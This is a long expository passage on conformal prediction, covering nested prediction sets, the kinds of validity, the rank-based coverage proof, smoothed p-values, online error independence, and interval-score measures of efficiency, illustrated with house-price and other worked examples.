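| Symmetric intervals | from ŷ − t to ŷ + t | distance between y and ŷ |
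| Scaled intervals, with predicted spread σ | from ŷ − tσ to ŷ + tσ | distance between y and ŷ, divided by σ |
| Conformalized quantile regression, with predicted quantiles a and b | from a − t to b + t | the larger of a − y and y − b |
| Density level sets, with predicted density f | labels with f(y) of at least 1/t | 1/f(y) |

Symmetric intervals have the same width for every object, so a 90% half-width of 40 thousand applies to both the terraced house and the villa. Scaled intervals, which Papadopoulos and colleagues already tried, are wider for objects with a larger predicted spread. If the predicted spread is 5 for the terraced house and 60 for the villa, and calibration gives t = 1.5, the terraced house gets [292.5, 307.5] and the villa [210, 390].

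Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out a weakness of scaling. The model of the spread learns from the residuals on the proper training set, which are too small and, with a neural network, can be close to zero everywhere. Calibration then restores the coverage by using a large value of t, but it cannot recover differences in spread between terraced houses and villas that the training residuals did not show.

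Their own method starts from quantile regression, which penalises errors unequally so that the model predicts a quantile instead of the mean. For the 95% quantile, each thousand by which the price exceeds the forecast adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each thousand by which it falls short adds 0.05. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is the one that the price exceeds 5% of the time. The predicted 5% and 95% quantiles form a raw 90% interval. Its actual coverage may be far from 90%, so the calibration step moves both ends outwards or inwards by the same amount.

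Suppose the raw interval for a house is [250, 340]. A price of 350 is 10 above the upper end, so its score is 10. A price of 300 is inside the interval, 40 from the nearer end, so its score is −40. If the threshold from the calibration set is 10, the final interval is [240, 350]. If the raw intervals were too wide on the calibration houses, the threshold is negative. A threshold of −10, for example, gives a final interval of [260, 330].

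Romano and colleagues compared the methods at the 90% level on 11 data sets, with 20 random splits of each. They rescaled the labels to have an average absolute value of 1. With neural networks, the average interval length was 2.16 for symmetric intervals, 1.81 for scaled ones and 1.40 for conformalized quantile regression, and all three covered about 90% of the labels. The raw quantile intervals had an average length of 1.49 and covered 88.5%.

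A negative threshold can push the lower end of a narrow raw interval above its upper end. With a threshold of −10, for example, a raw interval of [295, 310] would start at 305 and end at 300. Gupta and colleagues treat such a set as empty. The sets remain nested, but an empty set cannot contain the true value.

### Why the smallest sets are density level sets

If the forecaster knew the true distribution of the label, the smallest set with a given coverage would be a density level set, which contains every label whose probability density is above some threshold. If a set includes a stretch of prices with low density and leaves out an equally long stretch with higher density, swapping them keeps the size the same and raises the coverage, so the forecaster can then trim the set back to the given coverage. The forecaster can make this improvement unless every label inside the set has a density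 at least as high as every label outside.

Luo and Zhou derive the same result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best statistical tests. Lowering the density threshold can only add labels, so the level sets at different confidence levels are nested.

The sets need not be intervals, as in the example of houses with two clusters of prices. Suppose a parcel arrives between 9:00 and 9:30 with probability 30%, between 9:30 and 13:00 with probability 10%, and between 13:00 and 15:00 with probability 60%, with the arrival time spread evenly within each period. The density is 60% per hour in the first period, about 3% in the second and 30% in the third. The smallest 30% set is 9:00 to 9:30. The smallest 90% set consists of 9:00 to 9:30 and 13:00 to 15:00, which total two and a half hours. The shortest interval with 90% probability runs from 9:00 to 14:40 and is more than twice as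 long.

Sesia and Romano (2021), in *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms*, nevertheless prefer intervals. They imagine telling a doctor that a patient's blood pressure will be between 120 and 129, and then instead giving a set of five pieces in the same range, some separated by tiny gaps. The doctor could not tell whether the gaps were real or a result of overfitting, and would not act any differently. This argument is convincing for blood pressure but less so for the parcel, where the gap lets the customer go out for three and a half hours.

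Unlike level sets, the shortest intervals at different probability levels are not always nested. The shortest interval that contains the parcel's arrival with probability 30% is 9:00 to 9:30, and the shortest with probability 60% is 13:00 to 15:00. These intervals do not overlap, although both probabilities are exactly right. Sesia and Romano therefore impose nesting. They divide the range of labels into bins, estimate the probability of each bin, and find the shortest interval at a starting level close to the one they want. As the level increases from there, each interval must contain the previous one, and as it decreases, each must lie inside the previous one. If they started at 60% with the parcel, the 30% interval would have to lie between 13:00 and 15:00, and it would last an hour instead of half an hour.

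The score of a label is then the smallest index whose interval contains it, and calibration proceeds as usual. On simulated data with skewed labels, Sesia and Romano's 90% intervals averaged 3.2 in length, compared with 5.2 for conformalized quantile regression, and both methods had 90% coverage. Conformalized quantile regression is designed to leave out 5% of the labels at each end, while Sesia and Romano's method can leave out the whole 10% on the side where labels are sparse.

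"Smallest" can also mean two things. Gupta and colleagues describe the smallest set that covers 90% for each object separately, which requires a different density threshold for each object. Luo and Zhou minimise the average size for 90% coverage overall, which leads to one threshold for all objects. Suppose half the houses are terraced, with prices spread evenly over a range of 20 thousand, and half are villas, with prices spread evenly over a range of 200 thousand. Covering 90% of each type takes sets of size 18 thousand and 180 thousand, with an average of 99 thousand. Covering all the terraced houses and 80% of the villas also gives 90% coverage overall. This takes sets of size 20 thousand and 160 thousand, with an average of 90 thousand, but all the houses whose prices are missed are villas.

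In practice the density is unknown. Luo and Zhou use a quantile model to divide the range of labels into many intervals of equal estimated probability, which avoids estimating the density directly. The density is high where these intervals are short, so the prediction set consists of the intervals below a certain length. These sets are nested because raising the permitted length only adds intervals, although Luo and Zhou contrast their method with nested approaches. A poor estimate makes the sets larger than necessary, but calibration still ensures coverage.

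### The argument for nesting

The parcel example shows that sets can have the right probabilities without being nested. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström argue that anyone who attaches a confidence level to a set should insist on nesting all the same. They imagine a model that gives these sets of possible diagnoses for one patient:

| Confidence level | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 99% | healthy, pneumonia, bronchitis, asthma |
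| 90% | pneumonia, bronchitis, asthma |
| 70% | healthy, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) |

Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A 90% set excludes a diagnosis only if the evidence against it is strong enough for 90% confidence.
2. Evidence that is strong enough for 90% confidence is also strong enough for 70%, because the lower level demands less.
3. The sets at all levels rest on the same evidence about the same patient.
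4. Therefore every diagnosis outside the 90% set must also be outside the 70% set.

The table breaks this rule because "Healthy" and COPD are both in the 70% set but not in the 90% set. A doctor cannot tell from these sets whether COPD is a leading possibility or a remote one.

The model is inconsistent because it allows "healthy" at 70% but excludes it at 90%. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström also count it as a conflict that the model excludes "healthy" at 90% and allows it at 99%, but this is normal, because excluding a diagnosis at 99% takes stronger evidence. In the same way, a price of 350 is outside the house's 90% set and inside its 95% set.

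The first step is the most open to doubt. It is true of conformal prediction, which excludes a label because its p-value is too low. But someone could regard a 90% set simply as a set that contains the label with probability 90%. On that view, both parcel intervals are correct, and the 60% interval implies no particular evidence against an arrival at 9:15. The diagnosis table still could not give probabilities for this patient, because the 70% and 90% sets have no diagnosis in common and their probabilities would add up to at least 160%. However, a predictor can be valid on average over many patients and still produce such a pair of sets for one of them.

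Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström also use a "coin-flip predictor" to show that validity alone is a weak requirement. It ignores the data and returns the empty set with probability ε and the set of all labels otherwise, so it misses with probability exactly ε. If it flips a separate coin for each level, then 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7) the 90% set is empty while the 70% set contains every label, so the sets are not always nested. Requiring nested sets does not rule out this kind of predictor, because it could instead draw one uniform random number between 0 and 1 and return the empty set at every ε above that number. The sets would then be nested and exactly valid but just as useless, since nesting only makes the sets at different levels consistent with one another.

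Consistency matters most when several people use the same forecast. Ochoa Rivera and Tewari (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction*, give the example of hurricane forecasts, where emergency planners need different confidence levels because their locations and evacuation costs differ. Without nesting, a planner who asked for more confidence could receive a range that excluded outcomes a less cautious neighbour was preparing for. However, the sets that are best for some risk-averse users need not be nested.

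### When each level has its own calibration

Conformal sets built from one score are nested, because the 80% set contains the values with p-values above 0.2 and the 90% set contains those with p-values above 0.1. Conformalized quantile regression normally uses a different score at each level. An 80% set starts from the predicted 10% and 90% quantiles, and a 90% set from the 5% and 95% quantiles. Each set is valid, but because they are calibrated separately, part of the 80% set can fall outside the 90% set.

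Suppose half of all objects are of type A and half of type B, and let Y be the difference between the label and the centre of the raw interval. The raw intervals are nested for both types. There is plenty of calibration data, and calibration adds 3 to every half-width at the 80% level and 1 at the 90% level:

| | Raw 80% | Raw 90% | Calibrated 80% | Calibrated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | ±4 | ±5 | ±7 | ±6 |
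| Type B | ±1 | ±6 | ±4 | ±7 |

For type A, the 80% set is now wider than the 90% set. A label 6.5 above the centre is inside the 80% set but outside the 90% set.

Such numbers can occur. Suppose Y is within 6 of zero for 90% of type A objects and within 7 for 92%. For type B, suppose it is within 4 for 68% and within 7 for 90%. The coverage of the calibrated 80% sets is then the average of 92% and 68%, which is 80%. The 90% sets cover 90% of each type, so both levels have exactly the right coverage overall. The sets cross because the raw 80% intervals for type B are far too narrow. This increases the correction applied to both types, although type A doesn't need it.

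One repair is to use a single score for all levels, for example by keeping the raw 90% half-widths, 5 and 6, at every level and varying only the correction. The correction at 90% is still 1. If 80% of type A labels are within 5 of the centre and 80% of type B labels are within 6, which is compatible with the figures above, the correction at 80% is zero. The 80% sets are then ±5 and ±6, nested inside the 90% sets of ±6 and ±7. However, raw intervals designed for 90% may have the wrong relative widths at 50%.

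Another family in Gupta and colleagues' list avoids this. Its sets run from the predicted t quantile to the predicted 1 − t quantile, and calibration chooses t. Each object gets its own widths at every level, but the predicted quantiles must be in the right order, and models that fit each quantile separately can get the order wrong. The forecaster can fix this by sorting the predicted quantiles or by isotonic regression, which replaces them with the closest sequence that never decreases. In Romano and colleagues' experiments, only the two ends of a single interval could cross. A repair of this kind shortened the neural network intervals from 1.40 to 1.35 on average and left the coverage about the same.

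The forecaster has to reorder the sets before calibrating them. If the forecaster sorts the calibrated sets in the example, type A gets ±6 at 80% and ±7 at 90%, and the coverage of the 80% sets drops to 79%, the average of 90% and 68%. Isotonic regression would give type A ±6.5 at both levels, and the 80% sets would again cover less than 80% of labels if any type A labels lie between 6.5 and 7 from the centre. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) proves that both repairs can also spoil the calibration of online methods. These methods adjust a separate threshold for each level after every observation, and the thresholds can cross even with a single score.

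A forecaster who has already calibrated each level separately can make the sets nested without reducing coverage by only enlarging them. The new set at each level is the union of the old set with all the old sets at lower confidence levels. In the example, type A's 90% set widens slightly to ±7, the same as its 80% set, and type B's sets don't change. Coverage stays at 80% for the 80% sets and rises to 91% for the 90% sets.

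## What validity means

Validity connects the stated level of prediction sets to how often they miss the label. Nesting does not guarantee validity, since the 95% sets in a nested family can still miss half the labels.

### The condition

Let y be the true label of a new object. The family of sets Γ^ε is valid if

P(y ∉ Γ^ε) ≤ ε for every ε between 0 and 1.

The inequality has to hold for every probability distribution that the forecaster's assumptions allow. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) calls such a collection of distributions a model, and treats conformal prediction as the case where the model contains all exchangeable distributions. Since forecasters don't know which distribution their data come from, a method that is valid for only one distribution is risky. Gammerman and Vovk showed this with simulated data, in which each label was a weighted sum of five attributes plus normal noise.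 A Bayesian method that assumed the right distribution for the weights gave valid sets. When it instead assumed that the weights were typically a hundredth of their real size, its 90% sets contained only about 15% of the labels. A conformal predictor with the same wrong assumption gave wider sets that were still valid.

The probability P is over the past examples and the new one together. The set Γ^ε depends on the past examples, so it is random too, like the label. Gammerman and Vovk interpret validity by imagining many complete data sets, each generated with its own past examples and new example. The new label falls outside Γ^ε in at most a fraction ε of them, up to chance fluctuations.

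In each repetition of the house-price example, we draw 19 calibration houses, compute the model's residuals on them, form the interval, then draw a twentieth house and check whether its price falls inside. The largest residual was 60 thousand, so the 95% interval extended 60 thousand either side of the prediction. In the next repetition the largest residual might be 35 thousand, and in the one after, 110 thousand. The pricing model can stay the same throughout, because the guarantee holds for any given fitted rule. Over many repetitions, at most 5% of the new houses sell for a price outside their own interval.

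Intervals with a half-width of 60 thousand could miss far more than 5% of future houses if the draw of calibration houses was unlucky. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) describes this as a serious caveat for clinical use.

Real forecasters don't draw a new calibration set for every prediction. Gammerman and Vovk call this scheme artificial, and say it would be an exaggeration to claim, on this basis alone, that the forecaster controls the number of errors. They need a further theorem about successive predictions to support that claim.

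### At most, exactly and in the long run

The definition requires the probability of an error to be at most ε, so a forecaster's 95% prediction sets can contain the true value with probability 99% and still be valid. Zeni and colleagues call this requirement conservative validity, and use the term exact validity when the probability of an error equals ε.

Both properties concern one prediction at a time. Suppose a forecaster tosses a biased coin once, before making any predictions. With probability 5%, the forecaster predicts the empty set every time, and otherwise always predicts the set of all labels. Each prediction is then wrong with probability exactly 5%, but the forecaster's error rate over all the predictions is either 100% or 0%.

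*On-line predictive linear regression* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2005) distinguishes weak from strong validity. A predictor is weakly valid if each prediction misses with probability ε, and strongly valid if the misses at different steps are also independent. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) warns that a method with guaranteed coverage for each data point may not be even asymptotically valid when applied to a sequence.

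Asymptotic validity means that the share of errors tends to ε as the number of predictions grows. It doesn't guarantee anything about any particular prediction. A predictor that gives the empty set a million times and then has an error rate that tends to ε is asymptotically valid, even though its first million predictions are useless.

| Property | Requirement at error level ε |
|---|---|
| Conservative validity | Each prediction misses with probability at most ε |
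| Exact validity | Each prediction misses with probability exactly ε |
| Strong validity | Exact validity, and the misses are independent |
| Asymptotic validity | The share of misses tends to ε in the long run |

The names vary between authors. For example, Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström use "exactly valid" only for predictors that are strongly valid as defined in the table.

### The proof by ranks

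Conformal sets are conservatively valid whenever the examples are exchangeable. The proof uses the new house's score at its true price. The forecaster cannot compute this score before the sale, but the proof requires only that the score exist.

1. The fitted rule turns every house and its price into a residual in the same way. Since the n + 1 houses are exchangeable, their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.
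2. Suppose that no two scores are equal, and rank them from the largest down. The new house is equally likely to have each rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. If the new house has rank j, then j scores are at least as large as its own, counting itself. The p-value of the true price is therefore j/(n + 1).
4. The set Γ^ε excludes the true price exactly when this p-value is at most ε, which means that j is at most ε(n + 1).
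5. The number of such ranks is ε(n + 1) rounded down, and each has probability 1/(n + 1). The probability of a miss is therefore at most ε.

With 19 calibration houses and ε = 0.10, the set misses only if the new house is among the two worst of the 20, which has probability 2/20.

Ties can only make errors rarer. A score has a p-value of 0.10 or less when at most two of the 20 scores, including itself, are at least as large. No more than two scores can meet this condition, because if three did, the smallest of them would have at least three scores as large as itself. The new house's score is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the probability of a miss is at most 2 in 20, or 0.10.

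The proof does not require the pricing model to be good. If the model predicted a price of zero for every house, the new house would still be equally likely to have each rank, so the 95% intervals would still miss the true price at most 5% of the time, although they would be very wide.

In the original form of the method, the forecaster refits the model for every candidate label. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that only the fit using the true label determines whether the set contains that label. The rule treats all n + 1 examples alike in that fit, so the scores are exchangeable and the rest of the proof is the same.

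The rank argument can give nearly the same interval as a method that makes a much stronger assumption. In 1900, students of Emanuel Czuber repeatedly drew 100 balls from an urn and counted how many carried the number 1. Shafer and Vovk use the first 19 counts, which range from 10 to 22, to predict the twentieth. Ronald Fisher's 1935 formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives a 95% interval from 9.55 to 23.51. A conformal predictor that scores each count by its distance from the average gives an interval from 10 to about 23.8, assuming only that the counts are exchangeable. Counts are whole numbers, so both intervals contain the counts from 10 to 23, including the actual twentieth count, 16.

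### How far coverage can exceed the stated level

If there are no ties, the proof gives the exact probability of a miss, which is ε(n + 1) rounded down and then divided by n + 1. Rounding down removes less than one whole rank, so the probability is less than 1/(n + 1) below ε. The coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true label, therefore satisfies

1 − ε ≤ P(y ∈ Γ^ε) ≤ 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1).

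These are the bounds for the house-price family, where n + 1 is 20:

| Confidence level | Set for the house | Ranks that lead to a miss | Coverage without ties | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | [288, 312] | 1 to 10 | 50% | 55% |
| 80% | [272, 328] | 1 to 4 | 80% | 85% |
| 90% | [260, 340] | 1 and 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 91% | [240, 360] | 1 | 95% | 96% |
| 95% | [240, 360] | 1 | 95% | 100% |
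| 99% | the whole line | none | 100% | no limit |

The coverage is a property of the procedure that produced each set, over repeated draws of all 20 houses. It equals the stated level whenever ε(n + 1) is a whole number, as it is at 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%. At 91%, ε(n + 1) is 1.8, but the procedure can only exclude whole ranks, so it excludes one and the coverage is 95%. With 999 calibration houses, the coverage would exceed the stated level by at most 0.1 percentage points.

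Angelopoulos and colleagues also give an upper bound on coverage that allows for ties by adding the probability that the new score equals one of the others. The bound does not limit width, so a bad model still gives wide intervals, but they are no wider than its errors make necessary.

### Breaking ties at random

Ties among nonconformity scores can noticeably raise coverage above the confidence level. Shafer and Vovk predicted the species of an iris from the length of its sepal, using 24 other irises and a confidence level of 92%. Since 8% of 25 is exactly 2, the coverage without ties would be exactly 92%. They tried three nonconformity scores on 1,000 random samples. A score based on the average sepal length of each species gave correct sets 918 times, a nearest-neighbour score 959 times, and a score based on a support vector machine 957 times. The last two often give several plants the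 same score, and these ties made the sets correct more often but less informative about the species.

To make the coverage exact, the forecaster can draw a random number η, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and count each tied score as η instead of 1:

smoothed p-value = (number of scores larger than the new one + η × number of scores equal to it) / (n + 1)

The equal scores include the new one itself. Without ties, a new score of rank j has a smoothed p-value of (j − 1 + η)/(n + 1). The rank determines which of n + 1 equal slices of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the p-value, and η determines where in the slice it falls, so the p-value is uniformly distributed. If k scores are tied, the new one is among them with probability k/(n + 1), and η determines where the p-value falls in a slice k times as wide. Either way, the p-value of the true label is at most ε with probability exactly ε.

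Suppose we want 92% confidence for the house with a predicted price of 300. A price of 350 has a residual of 50, which only one calibration residual exceeds, so its smoothed p-value is (1 + η)/20. If η is above 0.6, this p-value is above 0.08 and the set includes 350. Ignoring the endpoints, the smoothed set is [260, 340] with probability 60% and [240, 360] with probability 40%. The procedure that gives the narrower interval covers 90% of prices and the one that gives the wider interval covers 95%, so the weighted average is 92%.

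At 99%, again leaving aside the endpoints, the smoothed set is the whole line with probability 80% and [240, 360] with probability 20%. This gives exactly 99% coverage, since 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 95% = 99%. But the finite interval appears only because η happened to be small, not because there is more evidence about the house. A bank could reasonably object if two identical loan applications received different intervals.

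A smoothed p-value is never larger than the ordinary one, so every smoothed set lies inside the ordinary set. Users who don't mind a little excess coverage can omit the random number, and Vovk and colleagues found that the difference is usually barely noticeable in practice. Smoothing is useful mainly because it simplifies the theory of successive predictions. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), which derives error guarantees for classifiers that may decline to answer, mainly uses smoothed predictors.

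### Successive predictions

In the online setting, the forecaster predicts one label, learns its true value, adds the example to the past data, and moves on to the next. For example, an estate agent might predict the price of each house before it sells, then add the sale to the calibration set.

The main result, stated by Gammerman and Vovk, is that if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, a smoothed conformal predictor makes errors independently at different steps, each with probability exactly ε. Its error rate therefore converges to ε by the law of large numbers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version without smoothing, for exchangeable examples whose scores are never tied. The errors are again independent, and the probability of an error at step t is at most ε and greater than ε − 1/t.

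The independence is surprising because the predictions share almost all their data. The first 50 sales all help to predict the price of the 51st house and also the price of the 52nd.

Suppose the agent has 19 calibration houses and gives 95% intervals for the next two without updating the calibration set. Each interval misses with probability 1/20. Both miss if the two new houses have the two largest residuals of all 21, which has probability 1/210. This is almost twice the probability of 1/400 that independent errors would give. After one miss, the probability of another is about 9.5%, because a miss makes it more likely that the calibration residuals were unusually small.

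If the agent does add the first new house to the calibration set, the first interval misses with probability 1/20 and the second with probability 1/21. For both to miss, the first new house must have a larger residual than the 19 old ones, and the second must have a larger residual still. This fixes the top two places in the order of the 21 residuals, so the probability is 1/420, which is the product of the two separate probabilities. A first miss suggests that the old residuals are unusually small, which would make a second miss more likely, but it also widens the next interval, and the two effects cancel.

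The general proof works backwards in time. It represents the 21 houses as tiles in a bag. Given the contents of the bag, each tile is equally likely to be the last house sold, and which one it is determines the last p-value. Once that tile is removed, each of the remaining 20 is equally likely to be the twentieth house, whatever the last one was, and which one it is determines the second-to-last p-value. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the p-values are independent. An error occurs exactly when a p-value is at most ε, so the errors are independent too.

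In 1,000 predictions at ε = 0.05, the expected number of errors is 50. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 7, so about 95% of forecasters will make between 37 and 63 errors. The forecaster who tosses a coin once has the same 5% probability of error for each prediction, but makes either no errors or 1,000.

Shafer and Vovk checked the theorem on the 9,298 handwritten digits, which they first put in random order to make them exchangeable. A conformal predictor without smoothing made 470 errors at the 95% level, compared with an expected 465.

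Fisher's 1935 interval has the same property, as do the standard textbook intervals for linear regression with normal noise. Fisher probably imagined people using the formula in many separate problems, where the errors are obviously independent. Vovk and colleagues mention two earlier papers that proved independence for linear regression but used it to test hypotheses rather than to make predictions.

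Without smoothing, ties can make the errors dependent. The predictor is still conservative, because it makes an error only when the smoothed predictor with the same scores also makes one. The smoothed predictor's errors are independent and each has probability ε, so the unsmoothed predictor's long-run error rate is at most ε.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster learns every label before making the next prediction, but few forecasters do. Gammerman and Vovk give the example of a mail-sorting centre that uses a program to read postcodes. The centre wouldn't need the program if a person supplied the right answer for every envelope, so more realistically a person checks every tenth envelope, or local post offices report mistakes some days later. With partial or late feedback, the forecaster gets only a weaker form of validity. If there is no feedback and the forecaster uses one calibration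 set for all predictions, independence fails, as it did for the agent who never updated. The long-run error rate then depends on the calibration set and equals ε only on average over calibration sets.

### Two valid predictors that give no information

A predictor that outputs every label for every object never makes an error, so it is conservatively valid at every level. Its sets are nested because they are all the same. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) observes that this predictor meets any coverage requirement with sets of the greatest possible length. Rejecting it requires comparing lengths as well as coverage.

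Demanding exact validity excludes a predictor that never makes errors, since its error rate is 0 and not ε, but it still allows the nested version of the coin-flip predictor, which uses one uniform random number U for all levels. If the forecaster draws a fresh U for each object, the errors are also independent, so this predictor is strongly valid.

Both predictors are conformal, and both come from giving every example the same nonconformity score. With ordinary p-values, the prediction set then always contains every label. With smoothed p-values, every label has the p-value η, which gives the nested coin-flip predictor with U = η.

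Less extreme versions of the trick are harder to spot. Suppose a forecaster's intervals contain only 85% of prices. The forecaster can raise the coverage to 95% by answering "any price" for a randomly chosen two-thirds of the houses. The intervals are then valid at the 95% level, but those for the remaining third of the houses still miss 15% of prices. A test that only counts errors cannot distinguish this forecaster from one with good 95% intervals.

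### Reading a valid set

The labels in a valid set need not be equally likely. Gammerman and Vovk note that a slight increase in ε may remove some of them. In their example of the patient with abdominal pain, the 95% set contains dyspepsia and cholecystitis, but the 90% set contains only dyspepsia.

For the house, the 50% set [288, 312] lies inside the 90% set [260, 340]. The 50% set is 24 thousand wide, and the rest of the 90% set is 56 thousand wide. Across all houses, half of the prices fall in their 50% sets and another 40% fall in the rest of their 90% sets. If those shares applied to this house, the average probability per thousand would be about three times as high in the 50% set as in the rest of the 90% set.

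Validity doesn't guarantee that the middle of an interval is the most likely part. Suppose some houses sell for either 180 to 220 thousand or 380 to 420 thousand, and a model predicts 300 thousand for all of them. The absolute residuals are between 80 and 120 thousand, so with plenty of calibration data the 90% interval is about 184 to 416 thousand. This interval is valid, but none of the houses sells for a price in the middle of it, between 220 and 380 thousand. The price of 300 thousand still has a p-value of 1 and belongs to every set in the family.

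Once the forecaster has seen a particular 95% set, the probability that it contains the label need not be 95%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes assuming otherwise as a common mistake. For example, a valid 95% procedure can produce the empty set, which cannot contain the label, or the set of all labels, which must contain it.

The iris experiment shows that the reading can also fail for sets that look ordinary. With the nearest-neighbour score, 795 of the 1,000 sets contained both species and so could not be wrong, and nine were empty. The other 196 contained a single species, and only 164 of these, or 84%, were correct. Someone who took a 92% set containing one species to be right with probability 92% would have been overconfident. With the score based on species averages, 441 of the 474 single-species sets, or 93%, were correct. A user cannot tell from validity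 alone which of these situations applies.

Shafer and Vovk interpret a probability of 95% as an offer to take either side of a bet at odds of 19 to 1. Before any data arrive, a forecaster with an exactly valid predictor can safely make this offer on whether the 95% set will contain the label, but may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the set. An opponent who saw the coin-flip predictor's set before betting would bet against every empty set and for every full one, and would never lose.

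In theory, an ordinary interval such as [240, 360] has some probability of containing the price, given the data. But that probability depends on the unknown distribution of prices, and assuming exchangeability is not enough to determine it. Fisher seems to have believed that his 95% would hold up against a gambler who had seen the past data, but later work proved him wrong. Most scientists who use his methods now follow the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who applied the 95% to the method and not to the interval it produces.

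## How informative valid sets are

Two forecasters can both give valid 90% intervals for house prices, one with intervals 80 thousand wide and the other 300 thousand wide. A buyer learns more from the narrower ones. Gammerman and Vovk call the informativeness of prediction sets their efficiency, and in regression a predictor with smaller sets is more efficient. If the examples are exchangeable, a conformal predictor is valid whatever nonconformity score it uses, so its designer only has to worry about efficiency. A better pricing model, or a score better suited to the data, makes the sets smaller without affecting their validity.

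### Mean width at each level

The simplest measure of efficiency is the mean width of the intervals over many test objects, computed separately for each confidence level. In the house example, the width grows from 24 thousand at 50% confidence to 120 thousand at 95%, and is infinite at 99%. A single infinite interval makes the mean width infinite, so Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström leave such intervals out of the average and report separately how often they occur.

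Which of two predictors is more efficient can depend on the confidence level. In Shafer and Vovk's petal-width example, the nearest-neighbour interval is slightly wider than the least-squares one at 96% confidence, but only about half as wide at 92%.

Mean interval width is a fair way to compare predictors only when they are all valid, because any predictor can halve the width of its intervals if it accepts more misses. Conformal predictors lose their validity guarantee when the examples are not exchangeable, and many other methods have no such guarantee. In these cases, Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström prefer a score that combines width and misses.

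### The interval score

For an interval from l to u at error level ε, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/ε) × (distance from the label to the interval).

The distance is zero if the label is inside the interval, and lower scores are better. At the 90% level ε is 0.1, so each thousand by which an interval misses the price adds as much to the score as 20 thousand of width.

Suppose two agencies use the same pricing model and both publish 90% intervals. Agency A's intervals extend 40 thousand either side of the prediction, and agency B's extend 20 thousand. For a house with a predicted price of 300 thousand, A gives [260, 340] and B gives [280, 320]. An interval's score is its width plus a penalty of 20 times the distance by which it misses the sale price. If the house sells for 310, A scores 80 and B scores 40. If it sells for 350, A misses by 10 and scores 80 + 20 × 10 = 280, while B misses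 by 30 and scores 40 + 20 × 30 = 640. At 322 they tie, because B's penalty for missing by 2 equals the difference in width of 40.

Now suppose that the model's errors on 20 new houses, in thousands, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 24, 28, 33, 40 and 60. These are the average scores for the two agencies and for three other half-widths:

| Half-width | Width | Houses missed | Average penalty | Average score |
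|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (agency B) | 40 | 6 | 86 | 126 |
| 28 | 56 | 3 | 49 | 105 |
| 33 | 66 | 2 | 34 | 100 |
| 40 (agency A) | 80 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 60 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

B's intervals are half as wide as A's, but they miss 30% of the prices and have a worse average score. Any half-width from 33 to 40 gives the lowest average score, 100. Adding 1 to the half-width makes every interval wider by 2, which raises the average score by 2. It also reduces the penalty for each missed house by 20, which lowers the average over the 20 houses by 1 per missed house. Widening the intervals therefore lowers the average score as long as they miss more than two of the 20 houses, or 10%.

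The same reasoning explains why a forecaster gets the best expected score by being honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that a house has a 7% chance of selling for more than 330. Raising the upper end of the interval from 330 to 331 adds 1 to the width but reduces the expected penalty by about 20 × 0.07 = 1.4, so the score improves on average. Raising it further helps until the chance of a price above the upper end falls to 5%. The same holds for the lower end, so the best interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of the forecaster's own distribution. For a general error level ε, the best interval leaves out a probability of ε/2 at each end. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, call scores with this property proper, meaning that forecasters have no incentive to misreport their beliefs.

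A fixed penalty for every miss would not have this property. It could lead a forecaster to report the narrowest intervals for the houses whose prices are hardest to predict. Suppose the score were the width in thousands plus 100 for any miss, and a villa's price were spread evenly over a range of 200 thousand. Each extra thousand of width would add 1 to the score and reduce the expected penalty by only 0.5, so the best interval would have zero width. For a terraced house with a price spread evenly over 20 thousand, each extra thousand would reduce the expected penalty by 5, so the best interval would cover the whole range.

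Mean width creates a milder version of this incentive. In the earlier example of terraced houses and villas, intervals that miss only villas have the same overall coverage as intervals that cover 90% of each type, but a smaller mean width (90 thousand compared with 99 thousand). The interval score, for which lower is better, favours equal coverage, at 104.5 compared with 110, because the narrower intervals miss villas by larger amounts.

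The interval score is less suitable for intervals that deliberately leave out more probability at one end. For a waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 60 minutes, the central 90% interval runs from about 3 to 180 minutes. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 138 minutes and is 22% narrower, but its expected score is worse, at 258 against 238, because waits longer than 138 minutes can exceed that limit by a lot. Someone who only cares whether the wait falls inside the interval could reasonably prefer the shorter one. Bracher and colleagues consider only central intervals and describe evaluating other kinds as conceptually challenging.

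### Scoring the whole family

A nested family contains an interval for each level, and a single score for the family has to combine them. Bracher and colleagues use a weighted average of interval scores, together with the absolute error of the median m. For K intervals, the weighted interval score is

[½ × |y − m| + the sum over levels of (ε/2) × (interval score at level ε)] / (K + ½).

The factor ε/2 cancels the 2/ε in the interval score, so a miss by 10 thousand adds 10 to the sum whichever interval misses. The factor also makes widths count for less at higher confidence levels, adding a quarter of the width to the sum at 50% confidence and a twentieth at 90%.

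For the house, take 300 as the median and use the 50%, 80% and 90% intervals, which are [288, 312], [272, 328] and [260, 340]:

| Sale price | Score at 50% | Score at 80% | Score at 90% | Weighted score | Absolute error of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 24 | 56 | 80 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 315 | 36 | 56 | 80 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 350 | 176 | 276 | 280 | 31.6 | 50 |

The weighted score is in the same units as the price. It is above zero even when the median is exactly right, because the forecaster expressed some uncertainty. When the median is far off, the score is lower than the absolute error, because the intervals allowed for some error.

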